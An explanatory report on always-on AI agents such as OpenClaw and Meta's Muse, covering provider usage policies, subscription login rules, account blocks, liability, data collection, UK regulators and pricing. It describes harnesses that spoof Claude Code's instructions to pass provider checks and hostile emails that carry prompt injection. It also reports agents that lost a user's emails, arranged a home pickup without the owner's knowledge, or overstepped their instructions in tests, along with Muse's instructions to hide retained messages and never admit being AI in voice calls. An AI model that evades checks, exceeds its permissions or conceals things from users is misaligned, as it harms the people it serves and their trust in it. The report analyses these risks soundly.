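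If websites may block any agent that identifies itself, developers have a reason to disguise their agents, which makes it harder for a shop to spot a hijacked one. But websites that have to admit every agent a customer sends lose a way to stop unsafe ones. Like Apple with Siri, Amazon also has its own product to protect when it decides which agents to admit. Its agent, Buy for Me, places orders on other companies' websites.

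## What do providers' usage policies require, and how are they enforced?

Operating systems and websites can block an agent, and so can the company that provides its model. An OpenClaw agent that runs on Claude sends its context to Anthropic before every step, so Anthropic can stop it on any computer by refusing those requests, whatever the owner has allowed. Providers set their conditions in usage policies and consumer terms. A usage policy lists forbidden uses and the cases in which a person must check the model's work. Consumer terms are the contract for an app or plan and cover payment, data and liability.

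### What the policies forbid and require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who sends text to its models, whether through its own apps, an API key or another company's product. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Most of the prohibitions concern deliberate abuse, such as fraud, malware and weapons. In September 2025, Anthropic added a section on breaking into computers and networks because agents, including its own, were becoming more capable, according to its *Usage policy update* (2025).

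An ordinary owner could also break some of the rules. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists tracking a person's online activity without consent as an example of forbidden use, so someone may use an agent to watch for new flats but not to follow a former partner's posts. Anthropic also forbids users to get around other services' terms. Amazon, for instance, won't let Muse shop on its site, Ma reports. An owner who disguised a Claude-based agent as an ordinary browser to shop at a store with a similar ban could lose access to Claude as well as the store account.

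Consumer agents that communicate directly with outside users must disclose that they are AI, and nobody may use Claude to convince people they are dealing with a human. An agent that answers a landlord in the tenant's name comes close to breaking this rule, especially if the landlord asks who is writing.

Anthropic requires human review only for what it calls high-risk uses. If Claude recommends a medical treatment, ranks job applicants or prepares a tax return, a qualified person with the authority to change the result must check it before anyone relies on it. Read literally, the rule could cover someone who has an agent fill in their own tax return, although it seems aimed at people who advise or decide about others. Carrying out a decision that a person has already made is exempt. This rule does not require review when an agent pays a bill, moves a meeting or empties an inbox, and Summer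 Yue's lost emails would not have counted as a high-risk case.

OpenAI and Google have similar rules on human review, but the providers differ more on logins and data. The OpenAI and Google entries below, and Anthropic's entry on training, reflect rules from December 2024 to February 2026, so details may have changed.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta (Muse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | A qualified person checks high-risk recommendations | Required for high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas | Required for automated decisions that could seriously harm someone's rights | Muse asks before sensitive actions |
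| Subscription login in an outside harness | Barred for products that route customers' requests through it | Allowed in OpenClaw | Barred for logins to its coding tool | Does not arise, since Meta supplies the harness |
| Responsibility | Users must keep their agents within the policy | Users answer for what they put in and what comes out | Users answer for how they use the output | Users answer for the agent's actions |
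| Training on what the agent reads | Chats, depending on a setting, but not raw content from connected services | Chats and content from connected apps, depending on a setting | Prompts and answers, but not the Gmail inbox directly | Interactions, unless the owner opts out |

The differences in the last row matter a great deal for an agent that reads email all day. A provider that trains only on the conversation may still receive a private email if the agent quotes it in an answer.

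### Which software may use a subscription

Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* reserves subscription logins for ordinary use of Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps. Outside developers may not offer a Claude login in their own products, route requests through a customer's plan, or collect and store customers' login tokens. They are supposed to use an API key instead and pay for each use. The usage policy also bans services that misrepresent which program is sending a request.

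Anthropic allows a company to host the unmodified Claude Code program and let each customer sign in with their own plan. Vexa, a third-party software product, relies on something similar: it starts the official program and never sends a subscription token directly to Anthropic's model API. A developer could build an always-on agent the same way, but it is unclear when round-the-clock use would stop being the "ordinary, individual usage" that Anthropic assumes in its advertised limits.

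Anthropic has also changed the rule. An earlier version barred the use of subscription tokens in every other product and tool, even those built with Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a kit for making agents. The commercial guide *Claude Code subscription*, from claudefa.st, reports two reversals in spring 2026, around the time of a change in billing. According to the guide, OpenClaw's documentation described use through Claude Code's command line as allowed again by late April. An owner's compliance could therefore have changed within weeks, even if the owner's setup stayed the same.

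### How a provider recognises its own harness

A provider can check which harness is calling its model roughly as follows.

1. The owner signs in on the provider's website. *Appendix G*, an analysis of Claude Code's source code, describes the process for subscribers. The program opens a browser page, the owner approves the login, and the program exchanges a one-time code for tokens that identify the account. A safeguard called PKCE proves that the program finishing the login is the one that started it, but it doesn't prove that this program is Claude Code.
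2. The harness attaches a token to each request. The provider can tell a subscription token from an API key and can reject one that arrives at the wrong service.
3. The provider compares the rest of the request with what its own harness sends, such as the program's name and version, the standing instructions at the start of the context and the names of the tools. Some outside harnesses copied Claude Code's opening instructions to pass this check.
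4. It looks at behaviour over time. Requests every half-hour, day and night, suggest a timer. But a programmer can also run Claude Code on a schedule, so this evidence is weak by itself.
5. If something looks wrong, the provider can refuse the request or act against the account. Anthropic may warn a suspected violator of its usage policy, slow or limit their access, or suspend or end it. It reserves the right to enforce its login rules without notice.

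A provider receives the agent's context, including any email the agent has just opened, along with the account, the time and the number of tokens. An official harness can also send telemetry (automatic reports on errors, delays and use). But the provider doesn't see everything that happens on the computer. If an agent runs a script that secretly deletes files, the provider sees only the command and the script's output, which may show nothing unusual.

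An outside developer can copy any fixed detail of the official harness, so the provider has to keep changing its checks. The provider can make the checks hard to bypass by adding secrets to the harness, but the harness runs on the user's computer, where a determined person can reverse-engineer it.

### The blocks of January and February 2026

On 9 January 2026, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had tightened its safeguards against tools that "spoof" Claude Code, or pose as it to use a subscription. Users of OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, found that their Claude logins had stopped working there. Shihipar said such harnesses produced unusual traffic without Claude Code's telemetry, which made it hard for Anthropic to help subscribers who asked about a usage limit or a ban. He acknowledged that the abuse filters had automatically banned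 some accounts and said Anthropic was reversing those bans.

Google restricted accounts the following month. Subscribers to AI Ultra, which cost about $250 a month, reported on Google's developer forum that they had lost access without warning after connecting OpenClaw through Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Varun Mohan, who works on Antigravity, wrote on X that a huge increase in "malicious usage" had made the service worse for other customers, so Google had to quickly cut off these users. He acknowledged that some of them hadn't known they were breaking the terms, and promised them a way to regain access.

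Both explanations were mostly about running the service, and neither was based on harm to the agents' owners. Mohan's word "malicious" also covered paying customers whose agents may have been doing harmless tasks such as sorting mail. OpenAI, by contrast, let subscribers use their logins in OpenClaw, so a provider could evidently offer such access if it was willing to handle the traffic.

Blocking an always-on agent without notice is itself a small safety problem. If the model stops answering after the agent has cancelled one hotel booking but before it has made another, the owner has no room and the agent can't write a message to explain. A harness can limit the damage by automatically sending a prewritten alert whenever it loses access to the model.

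### Do these rules make agents safer?

A provider that controls the harness can set cautious defaults, spot failures in its telemetry and send a fix to every user. These are advantages over OpenClaw, whose users have left many thousands of control servers open to the internet. The provider can also test the model and harness together. Opus 5's perfect record against attacks in browser tests, for example, applies only when the model runs in Anthropic's own software.

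But Anthropic lets the same outside harnesses use Claude with an API key. If an owner replaces the subscription login in OpenClaw with a key, the billing and contract change, but the agent keeps its files, accounts, skills and any unsafe behavior. Safety can therefore justify only a small part of the login rule, because a provider that considered a harness too dangerous would have to refuse it with either credential.

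An official harness isn't always safer. In Qu and colleagues' tests, run with the usual permission checks switched off, the same Anthropic model overstepped its instructions far more often in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, than in OpenHands, an outside one. Under those conditions, moving people from OpenHands to Claude Code would have made their agents less safe.

Outside harnesses also make independent scrutiny easier. OpenClaw's code is public, which helps explain why researchers have reported so many of its flaws. Researchers can still buy API access, so the login rule mainly raises their costs. Anthropic also forbids people to bypass its products' safeguards by prompt injection without its authorisation, which may be a bigger obstacle. Its policy exempts authorised security research from the rules on breaking into computers and on surveillance, but states no such exemption alongside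 this rule. Researchers may therefore need Anthropic's permission to test whether Claude follows instructions in a hostile email.

The login rule also doesn't restrict what an agent can access. One subscriber might start Claude Code from a Terminal window that has Full Disk Access, while another runs OpenClaw with a subscription login on an empty virtual machine. Only the OpenClaw set-up conflicts with the rule, though a mistake by Claude Code could do far more damage.

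### Who answers for a mistake?

Anthropic makes users responsible for keeping their agents within its usage policy, including anything the agents do through browsers and connected accounts. Meta's terms for Muse go further and hold users responsible for the agent's actions in general. After buying Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Meta made users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do there, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

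There is a reasonable case for such terms. Owners choose the tasks and permissions, and providers often can't know what an owner wanted. If providers had to pay for every bad purchase, they would probably interrupt people more often or refuse to handle money. It seems fair to hold an owner responsible for approving a payment when the prompt plainly showed a new account number.

Holding the user responsible seems much less fair in the case of Matt Robb. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes the case from Robb's posts. Robb let Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace sale. It negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and Robb didn't realise that anyone was coming. Meta said it was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authority Robb had already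 given it. Even if he had authorised it, someone who lets software negotiate a price might expect a bad deal but not expect a buyer to come to their home without their knowledge.

Yue had even less chance to foresee her problem, because she would have needed to know that a large inbox could make the harness drop her instruction. It makes sense to hold a harness's maintainers responsible for such a fault, since they can fix it once for everybody, whereas each owner would have to discover it separately. That works for a company such as Meta, but OpenClaw is free software, and making its volunteers pay for lost email could end the project.

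A provider's terms also don't determine what an owner owes anyone else. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. Robb's buyer could therefore argue that the sale was binding. Meta's terms would affect only whether Robb could recover a loss from Meta.

Paul reports that Mark Zuckerberg has dismissed calls for industry-wide safety standards, arguing that companies already have reasons to build safe products because they want customers' trust and need to avoid legal risk. The legal part of that argument becomes weaker as Meta's terms shift more of the losses from mistakes to users.

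### What Muse records about people

Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed the files that contain Muse's instructions, which owners can open. Every hour, Muse updates its notes on the owner and on people who appear in the owner's chats, messages and emails. The notes record how people met, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in a social group. Each night Muse also reviews the day's conversations.

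Muse tries to infer goals its owner hasn't mentioned and learn which of its prompts get a response. An example in its instructions describes a user who "responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". The instructions also tell Muse to strengthen its relationship with the owner by noticing inside jokes. In voice mode, it must never call itself AI.

A helpful assistant needs some of this information. Muse has to keep a note about a friend to remember their allergy when it plans a dinner. If someone keeps forgetting their medicine, it is useful to know when they respond to a nudge. The same knowledge could help Meta keep people using the app, and an owner would find it hard to tell the two purposes apart. *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, by the American privacy group EPIC, warns that the word "agent" may wrongly suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest.

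Meta didn't dispute *Time*'s findings. Its spokesperson said that Muse remembers what matters to its users, including information they choose to share about others, and that users decide how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget things. The friend with the allergy can't make those choices. When a user tells Muse to forget something, the original message may stay in the chat, and Muse has instructions not to mention this. Users can scroll back and find the message, but someone who has asked Muse to forget a diagnosis may see no reason to look.

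Meta keeps each owner's virtual machine separate, but the instructions describe agents on many machines that "teach each other through shared lessons". Muse is supposed to remove names and other identifying details before sharing a lesson. Meta says it uses the lessons to improve the product and doesn't pass them directly from one machine to another. Even without names, a lesson about a surgeon with triplets in a small town might identify someone, unlike one about the best hour for a reminder. The instructions don't show how reliably Muse removes such details.

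Meta says it doesn't share conversations or data on the machine with its advertising systems, and that people can opt out of having their interactions train its models. Neither statement makes clear whether opting out also stops the agent from sharing lessons. In the confidential version Meta has promised, encryption would stop Meta from reading the machine, but the agent could still send lessons out unless Meta turned that off.

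Some Meta staff feared a more direct leak, in which Muse would mix up conversations between accounts. *Time*'s findings concern what Muse does when it works as intended, so they don't depend on whether that happened.

### What regulators have done

On 24 November 2026, the day Muse launched in Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, announced that Meta had made its terms fairer after several weeks of talks (CMA, 2026). It didn't specify which clauses had changed. The CMA expects terms to contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. It also expects suppliers to explain the risks both at sign-up and during use, because they will always know far more about the product than their customers do.

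Under British law, an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer. A clause that made someone in Robb's position responsible for everything Muse did might therefore not bind them, even if they had accepted it, though a court would have to decide whether it was unfair.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, secured a voluntary scheme under which Meta will monitor Muse and report to it, though data protection law applies to Meta either way. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the ICO said it had told Meta that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public should include friends and relatives who appear in Muse's notes but never signed up. In *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, Stan (2026) reported in October that ten AI developers had already changed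 their data practices after pressure from the ICO. Richard Nevinson of the ICO said then that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

The Financial Conduct Authority has warned technology companies to check whether their agents provide regulated services, such as payments or financial advice. A company isn't exempt just because it calls itself a technology provider, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). If an agent that moves someone's savings counts as a payment service, its provider would have legal duties that it couldn't remove by changing its usage policy.

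British regulators also ruled out "my agent did it" as a defence for organisations, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. That helps customers harmed by a company's agent, but it doesn't settle how a household and its provider should divide a loss.

None of the statements on Muse's launch announced a fine or an order against Meta. The CMA says it will act if it has concerns about how Muse works in practice. It advises people to check an agent's settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards, and suggests that some may want to start slowly. The CMA and the other regulators have also opened a public form where people can describe their experiences with agents, which will give the regulators a source of complaints independent of the providers' records.

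## How does pricing change the way agents are set up and used?

A provider's login rules also determine whether an owner pays a flat rate or by the token. The price affects how often the owner lets the agent wake, how much it reads each time, which model does the reading, and how many safety checks seem worth paying for.

### Flat rates, meters and free allowances

With a flat rate, the owner pays a fixed monthly price and can use the model up to a limit. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists Claude Pro at $20 a month, with one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly. Max costs $100 and gives five times Pro's usage. Ultra costs $200, gives ten times Pro's weekly usage and has no five-hour limit for verified accounts.

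With metered pricing, the provider charges for each token, so an agent that reads twice as much costs roughly twice as much. With a free allowance, the owner pays nothing up to a limit, which for Muse's free tier is 100 million tokens a week, SiliconANGLE reports.

A flat rate works only if most customers use much less than their limits allow. Suppose 100 people pay $20 each, and each costs the provider $10 to serve. The provider takes in $2,000 and spends $1,000. If ten of those people connect agents that cost $150 each to serve, the provider spends $2,400 and loses $400. People stop chatting with a model when they go to bed, but an agent can keep using the plan all night. The limits cap what any one subscriber can cost, but providers presumably set them expecting that few people will reach them.

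### What an agent costs if it wakes every half-hour

An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and reads 50,000 tokens each time uses 2.4 million tokens a day. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, it costs $12 a day or $360 a month, 18 times the price of a $20 subscription. The same agent uses 16.8 million tokens a week, only about a sixth of Muse's free allowance.

OpenClaw estimates that each wake-up uses about 100,000 tokens if the agent rereads its whole conversation history, and 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts a fresh session.

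| Set-up | Tokens a day | Cost a month at $5 per million | Share of Muse's free allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens every 30 minutes | 4.8 million | $720 | 34% |
| 50,000 tokens every 30 minutes | 2.4 million | $360 | 17% |
| 50,000 tokens every hour | 1.2 million | $180 | 8% |
| 5,000 tokens every 30 minutes | 240,000 | $36 | 2% |
| 5,000 tokens every hour | 120,000 | $18 | 1% |

These figures leave out the model's answers, which cost more per token than input but are usually short when the agent has nothing to report.

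Providers also charge less for cached input, meaning text they have recently processed and stored. OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, a guide to connecting Claude models, lists Opus 5.5's prices per million tokens as $4 for ordinary input, $5 for putting text in a cache that lasts five minutes, and $0.20 for reading it from there. On this model, the half-hourly agent would cost $288 a month without caching, or $14.40 if it could read all its input from the cache.

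A five-minute cache expires long before the next wake-up. If the agent calls the model only once per wake-up, caching raises the monthly bill from $288 to $360, because the owner pays to store text that the agent doesn't reuse. Caching helps when the agent makes several calls in quick succession. With five calls per wake-up, each reading the same 50,000 tokens, caching cuts the monthly bill from $1,440 to about $418.

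### The change of 4 April 2026

Until April 2026, many people ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription. On 3 April, Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code at Anthropic, announced on X that subscriptions would stop covering outside harnesses. The change took effect the next day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). It applied first to OpenClaw, and Anthropic said it would apply to all other outside harnesses within weeks. Owners could still use Claude in OpenClaw, but they had to pay per token, either with an API key or through "extra usage", a metered addition to their subscription.

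Anthropic gave capacity as its reason for the change. "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools," Cherny wrote in a statement quoted in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*. He added that Anthropic was prioritising customers who used its own products and API. He did not present the change as a safety measure.

Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit equal to their monthly fee, which they had to claim by 17 April. It also gave them discounts of up to 30% on extra usage bought in advance. For a Pro subscriber, the $20 credit would have paid for less than two days of running the half-hourly agent in the example.

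Estimates of Anthropic's past subsidy vary widely. The Next Web reports that heavy users' usage would have cost more than five times what they paid if it had been billed through the API. It also says that an OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of model time. At $5 per million tokens, that would be 200 million to a billion tokens a day, at least 80 times what the agent in the example uses. Some agents may use that many tokens, but an agent that mostly checks a mailbox does not.

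Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and by then worked for Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had copied popular features into its own closed harness and then "lock[ed] out open source". He and the investor Dave Morin had tried to dissuade Anthropic, but by their account they only delayed the change by a week.

Both explanations could be true. Always-on agents use far more tokens than people who chat, and Anthropic had already tightened its limits at busy times. But the change also favoured Anthropic's own products, since Claude Code remained part of the subscription. People on Anthropic's paid plans can now schedule tasks too, so the company sells some unattended work at a flat rate when it runs in Anthropic's own software.

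### The June plan and what applies now

On 13 May, Anthropic announced a different arrangement that would begin on 15 June. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that can run Claude, explained the change to its users the next day. Chat and ordinary use of Claude Code would still count toward the subscription's limits. Outside tools and automated use of Claude Code would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20 on Pro and $100 or $200 on Max, depending on the version. Once the credit ran out, the subscriber would pay API prices or wait for the next month's credit.

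A credit equal to the full subscription price would cover much less agent use than the subscription had, according to Zed. It estimated that subscriptions had been giving agents 15 to 30 times as much use as the same money would buy through the API. By that estimate, a $20 plan covered $300 to $600 worth of use, enough for the $360 agent in the example. The new credit would have covered less than two days of that agent's use. Zed sells access to models itself, so it had an interest in the comparison.

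Anthropic paused its planned billing change for the Claude Agent SDK on the day it was due to start. *Anthropic hits pause on Claude Agent SDK billing change for now* reports that the company gave no date for a revised version. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that outside apps and automated use of Claude Code "still draw from your subscription limits".

This partly reverses the April change. *Switching OpenClaw to CLI backends for Claude and Codex* (2026) describes running OpenClaw through Anthropic's official command-line program on 9 April, when Anthropic still charged for that as extra usage. According to OpenClaw's current guide, the same route draws on the plan's limits.

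Billing is less clear when a harness uses the subscription login to send requests itself instead of starting Claude Code. Invidious Musings' *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) describes trying this in July with Pi, a coding harness. Pi displayed a warning that Anthropic would charge per token, outside the plan's limits, and the post reports that Anthropic did. That conflicts with Anthropic's June statement about outside apps. Anthropic may have been treating direct requests differently from those sent through Claude Code, but its notice doesn't make that distinction. The billing also doesn't establish whether a product complies with Anthropic's login rules.

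On 7 October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to some plans. The cheaper Max plan gets $100 and the more expensive one, now sold as Ultra, gets $200, according to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. Pro subscribers get none. Unlike the credits planned for June, these come on top of the plan's ordinary limits.

| How OpenClaw connects to Claude | What the owner pays | What happens at the limit |
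|---|---|---|
| Through Claude Code, signed in with a subscription | The flat monthly fee | The agent waits for the limit to reset, or the owner pays API prices for more |
| With an API key | A price per token | The agent stops when the balance runs out, unless automatic reloading is on |
| With an API key covered by monthly credits | Nothing extra until the credits run out | The agent stops until the next credits arrive, unless the account has other credits |

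The $100 credit would run the half-hourly agent for about eight days at $5 per million tokens. It would run the version that reads only 5,000 tokens each time for a month, with $64 left over. So the credits give owners a reason to keep wake-ups small, while flat-rate pricing gives them little reason to do so until the agent reaches a limit.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta offer

OpenAI took the opposite approach to Anthropic's in April. *Switching OpenClaw to CLI backends for Claude and Codex* found that Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding program, lets OpenClaw draw on a ChatGPT subscription. By June, OpenClaw was also directing users to subscription-style plans from three Chinese services, Qwen Cloud, MiniMax and Z.AI. MiniMax lets customers use one subscription in every supported tool, and usage in all of them counts toward the same limits. Sharing limits is one way to contain traffic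 from outside harnesses, but it doesn't show that flat-rate access for those harnesses is profitable.

Google doesn't let outside harnesses use its coding tool's subscription login, so someone who wants to use Gemini in OpenClaw will normally need an API key and pay per token.

Meta gives Muse's owners a much larger usage allowance. *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the $20 plan includes 500 million "Muse tokens" a week and the $100 plan includes 3 billion. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* calls the plans Power and Maximum. Someone who used the whole $20 allowance would pay less than one cent per million tokens. A Muse token may not match the token an API customer pays for, so any comparison with API prices is only approximate.

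Even the free allowance would cover 2,000 wake-ups a week at 50,000 tokens each, or one every five minutes. A Gizmodo writer who tested how much Muse would produce for free called the volume "disturbing" and expected the pricing to change eventually. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for most people and that the paid plans cover the computing costs of heavier use.

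The low price probably reflects cheap models as well as Meta's willingness to spend. In November, Meta began selling access to Muse Ember, a model for repeated agent tasks. It costs $0.10 per million tokens of ordinary input and $0.004 per million tokens of cached input, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026). At those prices, 100 million input tokens cost between $0.40 and $10, depending on how many were cached. Meta's own costs for running the Muse agent may be quite different.

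### Where saving money also makes an agent safer

An owner who pays for every wake-up has a reason to ask whether each one is needed. The agent can misread something or invent an update any time it wakes, so cutting wake-ups that do no useful work should prevent some mistakes. Waking it every hour instead of every half hour would halve the number of times it could make such a mistake.

Waking an agent only once an hour helps less against attackers. A hostile email that arrives at 10:05 will still be in the inbox at 11:00, so the schedule only delays the attack.

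Restricting the hours is more useful. OpenClaw can limit its regular wake-ups to a period such as 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. In the example, that would cut the number from 48 to 26 a day and the monthly cost from $360 to $195. These wake-ups would also happen when the owner is more likely to be awake to notice a problem. However, an urgent message at 11 p.m. would have to wait until morning.

OpenClaw already has some defaults that avoid unnecessary use, such as the longer interval between wake-ups for Claude subscription logins. Its standard wake-up instructions also tell the model not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. This saves tokens and reduces the risk that the agent will restart a task its owner has forgotten.

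An owner could also have an ordinary program check for new mail and wake the model only when there is some. The program would use no tokens and couldn't follow instructions hidden in an email. If new messages turned up at six of the 48 daily checks, the cost in the example would fall from $360 to $45 a month. The model would still read every email, including malicious ones, but it would have far fewer chances to invent news when there was none.

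A free allowance removes most of this pressure. Muse's owners can adjust how proactive it is, but those on the free tier save no money by doing so. Meta pays for the extra work, so it has a reason to limit idle use, but it also benefits if people hear from Muse often and keep using it. If owners paid for each message, Meta might use fewer of the built-in prompts that push Muse to engage them, but that is a guess.

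### Where saving money makes an agent less safe

The easiest way to cut the bill is to choose a cheaper model. The agent that reads 2.4 million tokens a day reads 72 million in a 30-day month. Without caching, and excluding the cost of its answers, switching models would change its monthly bill as follows.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $720 |
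| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $288 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $144 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $7.20 |
| Meta Muse Ember | $0.10 | $7.20 |

An owner would save more by switching from Opus to Haiku than by waking Opus once every ten hours. Someone choosing a model by price may not check how well it resists prompt injection, though a cheap model isn't necessarily easier to hijack.

OpenClaw's advice on saving money conflicts with its advice on security. For wake-ups, it suggests cutting costs with a cheaper model such as llama3.2:1b, a very small model that can run on the owner's computer. But it also recommends a strong model of the latest generation to reduce the risk of prompt injection, according to TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about*. If the agent reads new mail during wake-ups, following the cost advice means the weakest model reads strangers' messages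 when nobody is watching.

OpenClaw's documentation warns that if wake-ups share the main conversation, the smaller, cheaper model used for them may also handle the owner's next request. The documentation describes this as a technical problem, because the conversation may be too long for that model. It is also a safety problem, because an owner who asks for something delicate may believe that a much better model is handling it. Running wake-ups in a separate session avoids this.

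Owners can also save money by giving the model less to read, which has mixed effects. A fresh session sends less private history to the provider and is less likely to need compaction, the process that made Summer Yue's agent lose her instruction. But it also lacks anything the owner said in an earlier conversation, such as "don't delete anything until I've checked". OpenClaw's lightest setting also leaves out the workspace files it normally loads at startup, which can include SOUL.md. An owner who turns this on could save most of the cost of each wake-up but unknowingly remove the agent's rules from the context. Limits on tools and credentials would still apply.

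Metering also makes safety checks cost money. If a second model reads the same context to look for hidden instructions, at the same price, the bill in the example doubles to $720. A check by Haiku or Muse Ember would add only about $7. An agent that reads a script before running it also uses more tokens than one that just runs it, and careful owners may notice this mainly as a higher bill. This is an inference from the prices and doesn't show that owners have turned checks off.

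Some discounts require the agent's owner to give up information. Meta sells a "contributor" version of Muse Spark 1.3, a model available to developers, for $0.10 per million input tokens instead of $1.25, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*. In the example, that would cut the monthly bill from $90 to $7.20. Siegler's *If You're Not Paying for the Tokens* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that customers of the cheap tier for Meta's coding agent must agree to provide feedback to improve it. If that feedback includes what the model reads, someone who used the same tier for an email agent would be giving Meta other people's emails in exchange for the discount.

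### What owners did after the price rose

There is little evidence that higher prices pushed people to weaker models. Axios reports that some OpenClaw users were exploring models they could run themselves after the April change. *Switching OpenClaw to CLI backends for Claude and Codex* describes setting up both Claude, which was charged as extra usage, and OpenAI's Codex, which was covered by a ChatGPT subscription. OpenClaw listed alternative subscriptions, but the list doesn't show how many people switched to them.

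These accounts support the claim that some owners looked for cheaper access, but they don't show that those owners' agents became easier to hijack. Someone who moved from Claude to OpenAI may have chosen an equally resistant model, and someone who explored a local model may not have given it access to a mailbox. To measure the effect on safety, researchers would need to know which models owners used before and after April, and what access their agents had.

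Owners were also trying to save tokens before the April change. OpenClaw's code history shows that a developer added an option to start a fresh session at each wake-up on 14 March, three weeks before the change. The developer listed as a benefit that it cut token use from about 100,000 to between 2,000 and 5,000. People who already paid by API key had the same reason to want this option.

An owner who runs a model at home pays for hardware and electricity but not for each token, so the pressure to limit idle running largely disappears. The contents of the mailbox can also stay at home, which isn't the case if the owner rents the same open-weight model from a company online.

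### Spending caps as a safety limit

A mistake in an agent's schedule can become expensive overnight. OpenClaw reads an interval without a unit as minutes, so an owner who wants hourly wake-ups and types "1" gets one every minute. At 50,000 tokens per wake-up and $5 per million tokens, that costs $15 an hour. Over an eight-hour night, the agent would spend $120, compared with $4 at the default interval.

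TechRadar recommends setting a spending limit with the provider as well as in OpenClaw, because the provider's limit is more reliable. The provider can refuse the next request even if the harness is faulty or an attacker controls it. In the example, a $50 limit would stop the agent after three hours and 20 minutes.

Anthropic offers several ways to limit spending. It says subscribers who continue past their plan's limits at API prices can set a maximum. The monthly API credits also act as a cap if the account has no other money in it and automatic reloading is off. Discounted bundles work less well as a cap because individual subscribers can buy up to $2,000 worth a month, then keep spending without the discount.

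In November, Anthropic began testing Linked Billing, which lets an outside app charge its model use to a customer's Claude account without the customer sharing an API key. Customers can set a monthly maximum for each app, and for apps still in testing they must set a maximum of $50 or less, according to TMTPost's *Claude关联计费测试上线，第三方应用AI消费能“按需结算”*. This protects customers because the app never holds a reusable key and a fault in it can't spend more than the maximum.

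A monthly cap, however, can be slow to reveal a fault. An owner whose agent normally costs $360 a month needs a cap at least that high, and a fault on the first night could use a third of it before anyone noticed. Buying $50 of credit at a time, with automatic reloading off, would expose the fault sooner, but the owner would have to top up about every four days. OpenClaw can also display daily spending from Anthropic's billing records, but this requires an administrator's key, which adds another powerful credential to the agent's machine.

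Spending caps can also cause harm. Like a block by the provider, a cap may stop the agent halfway through a job. A stranger could also use up the budget by sending many very long emails, and the agent would then miss an important message. A warning at half the limit would give the owner time to investigate.

A cap on model use limits only the bill for the model. In the example, ten calls at 50,000 tokens each cost $2.50, and ten calls could be enough for an agent to empty an inbox or send a stranger a bank statement. The cap also doesn't limit what the agent spends in shops or transfers from a bank account, so an owner who wants to limit those losses needs a separate cap on the card or account.
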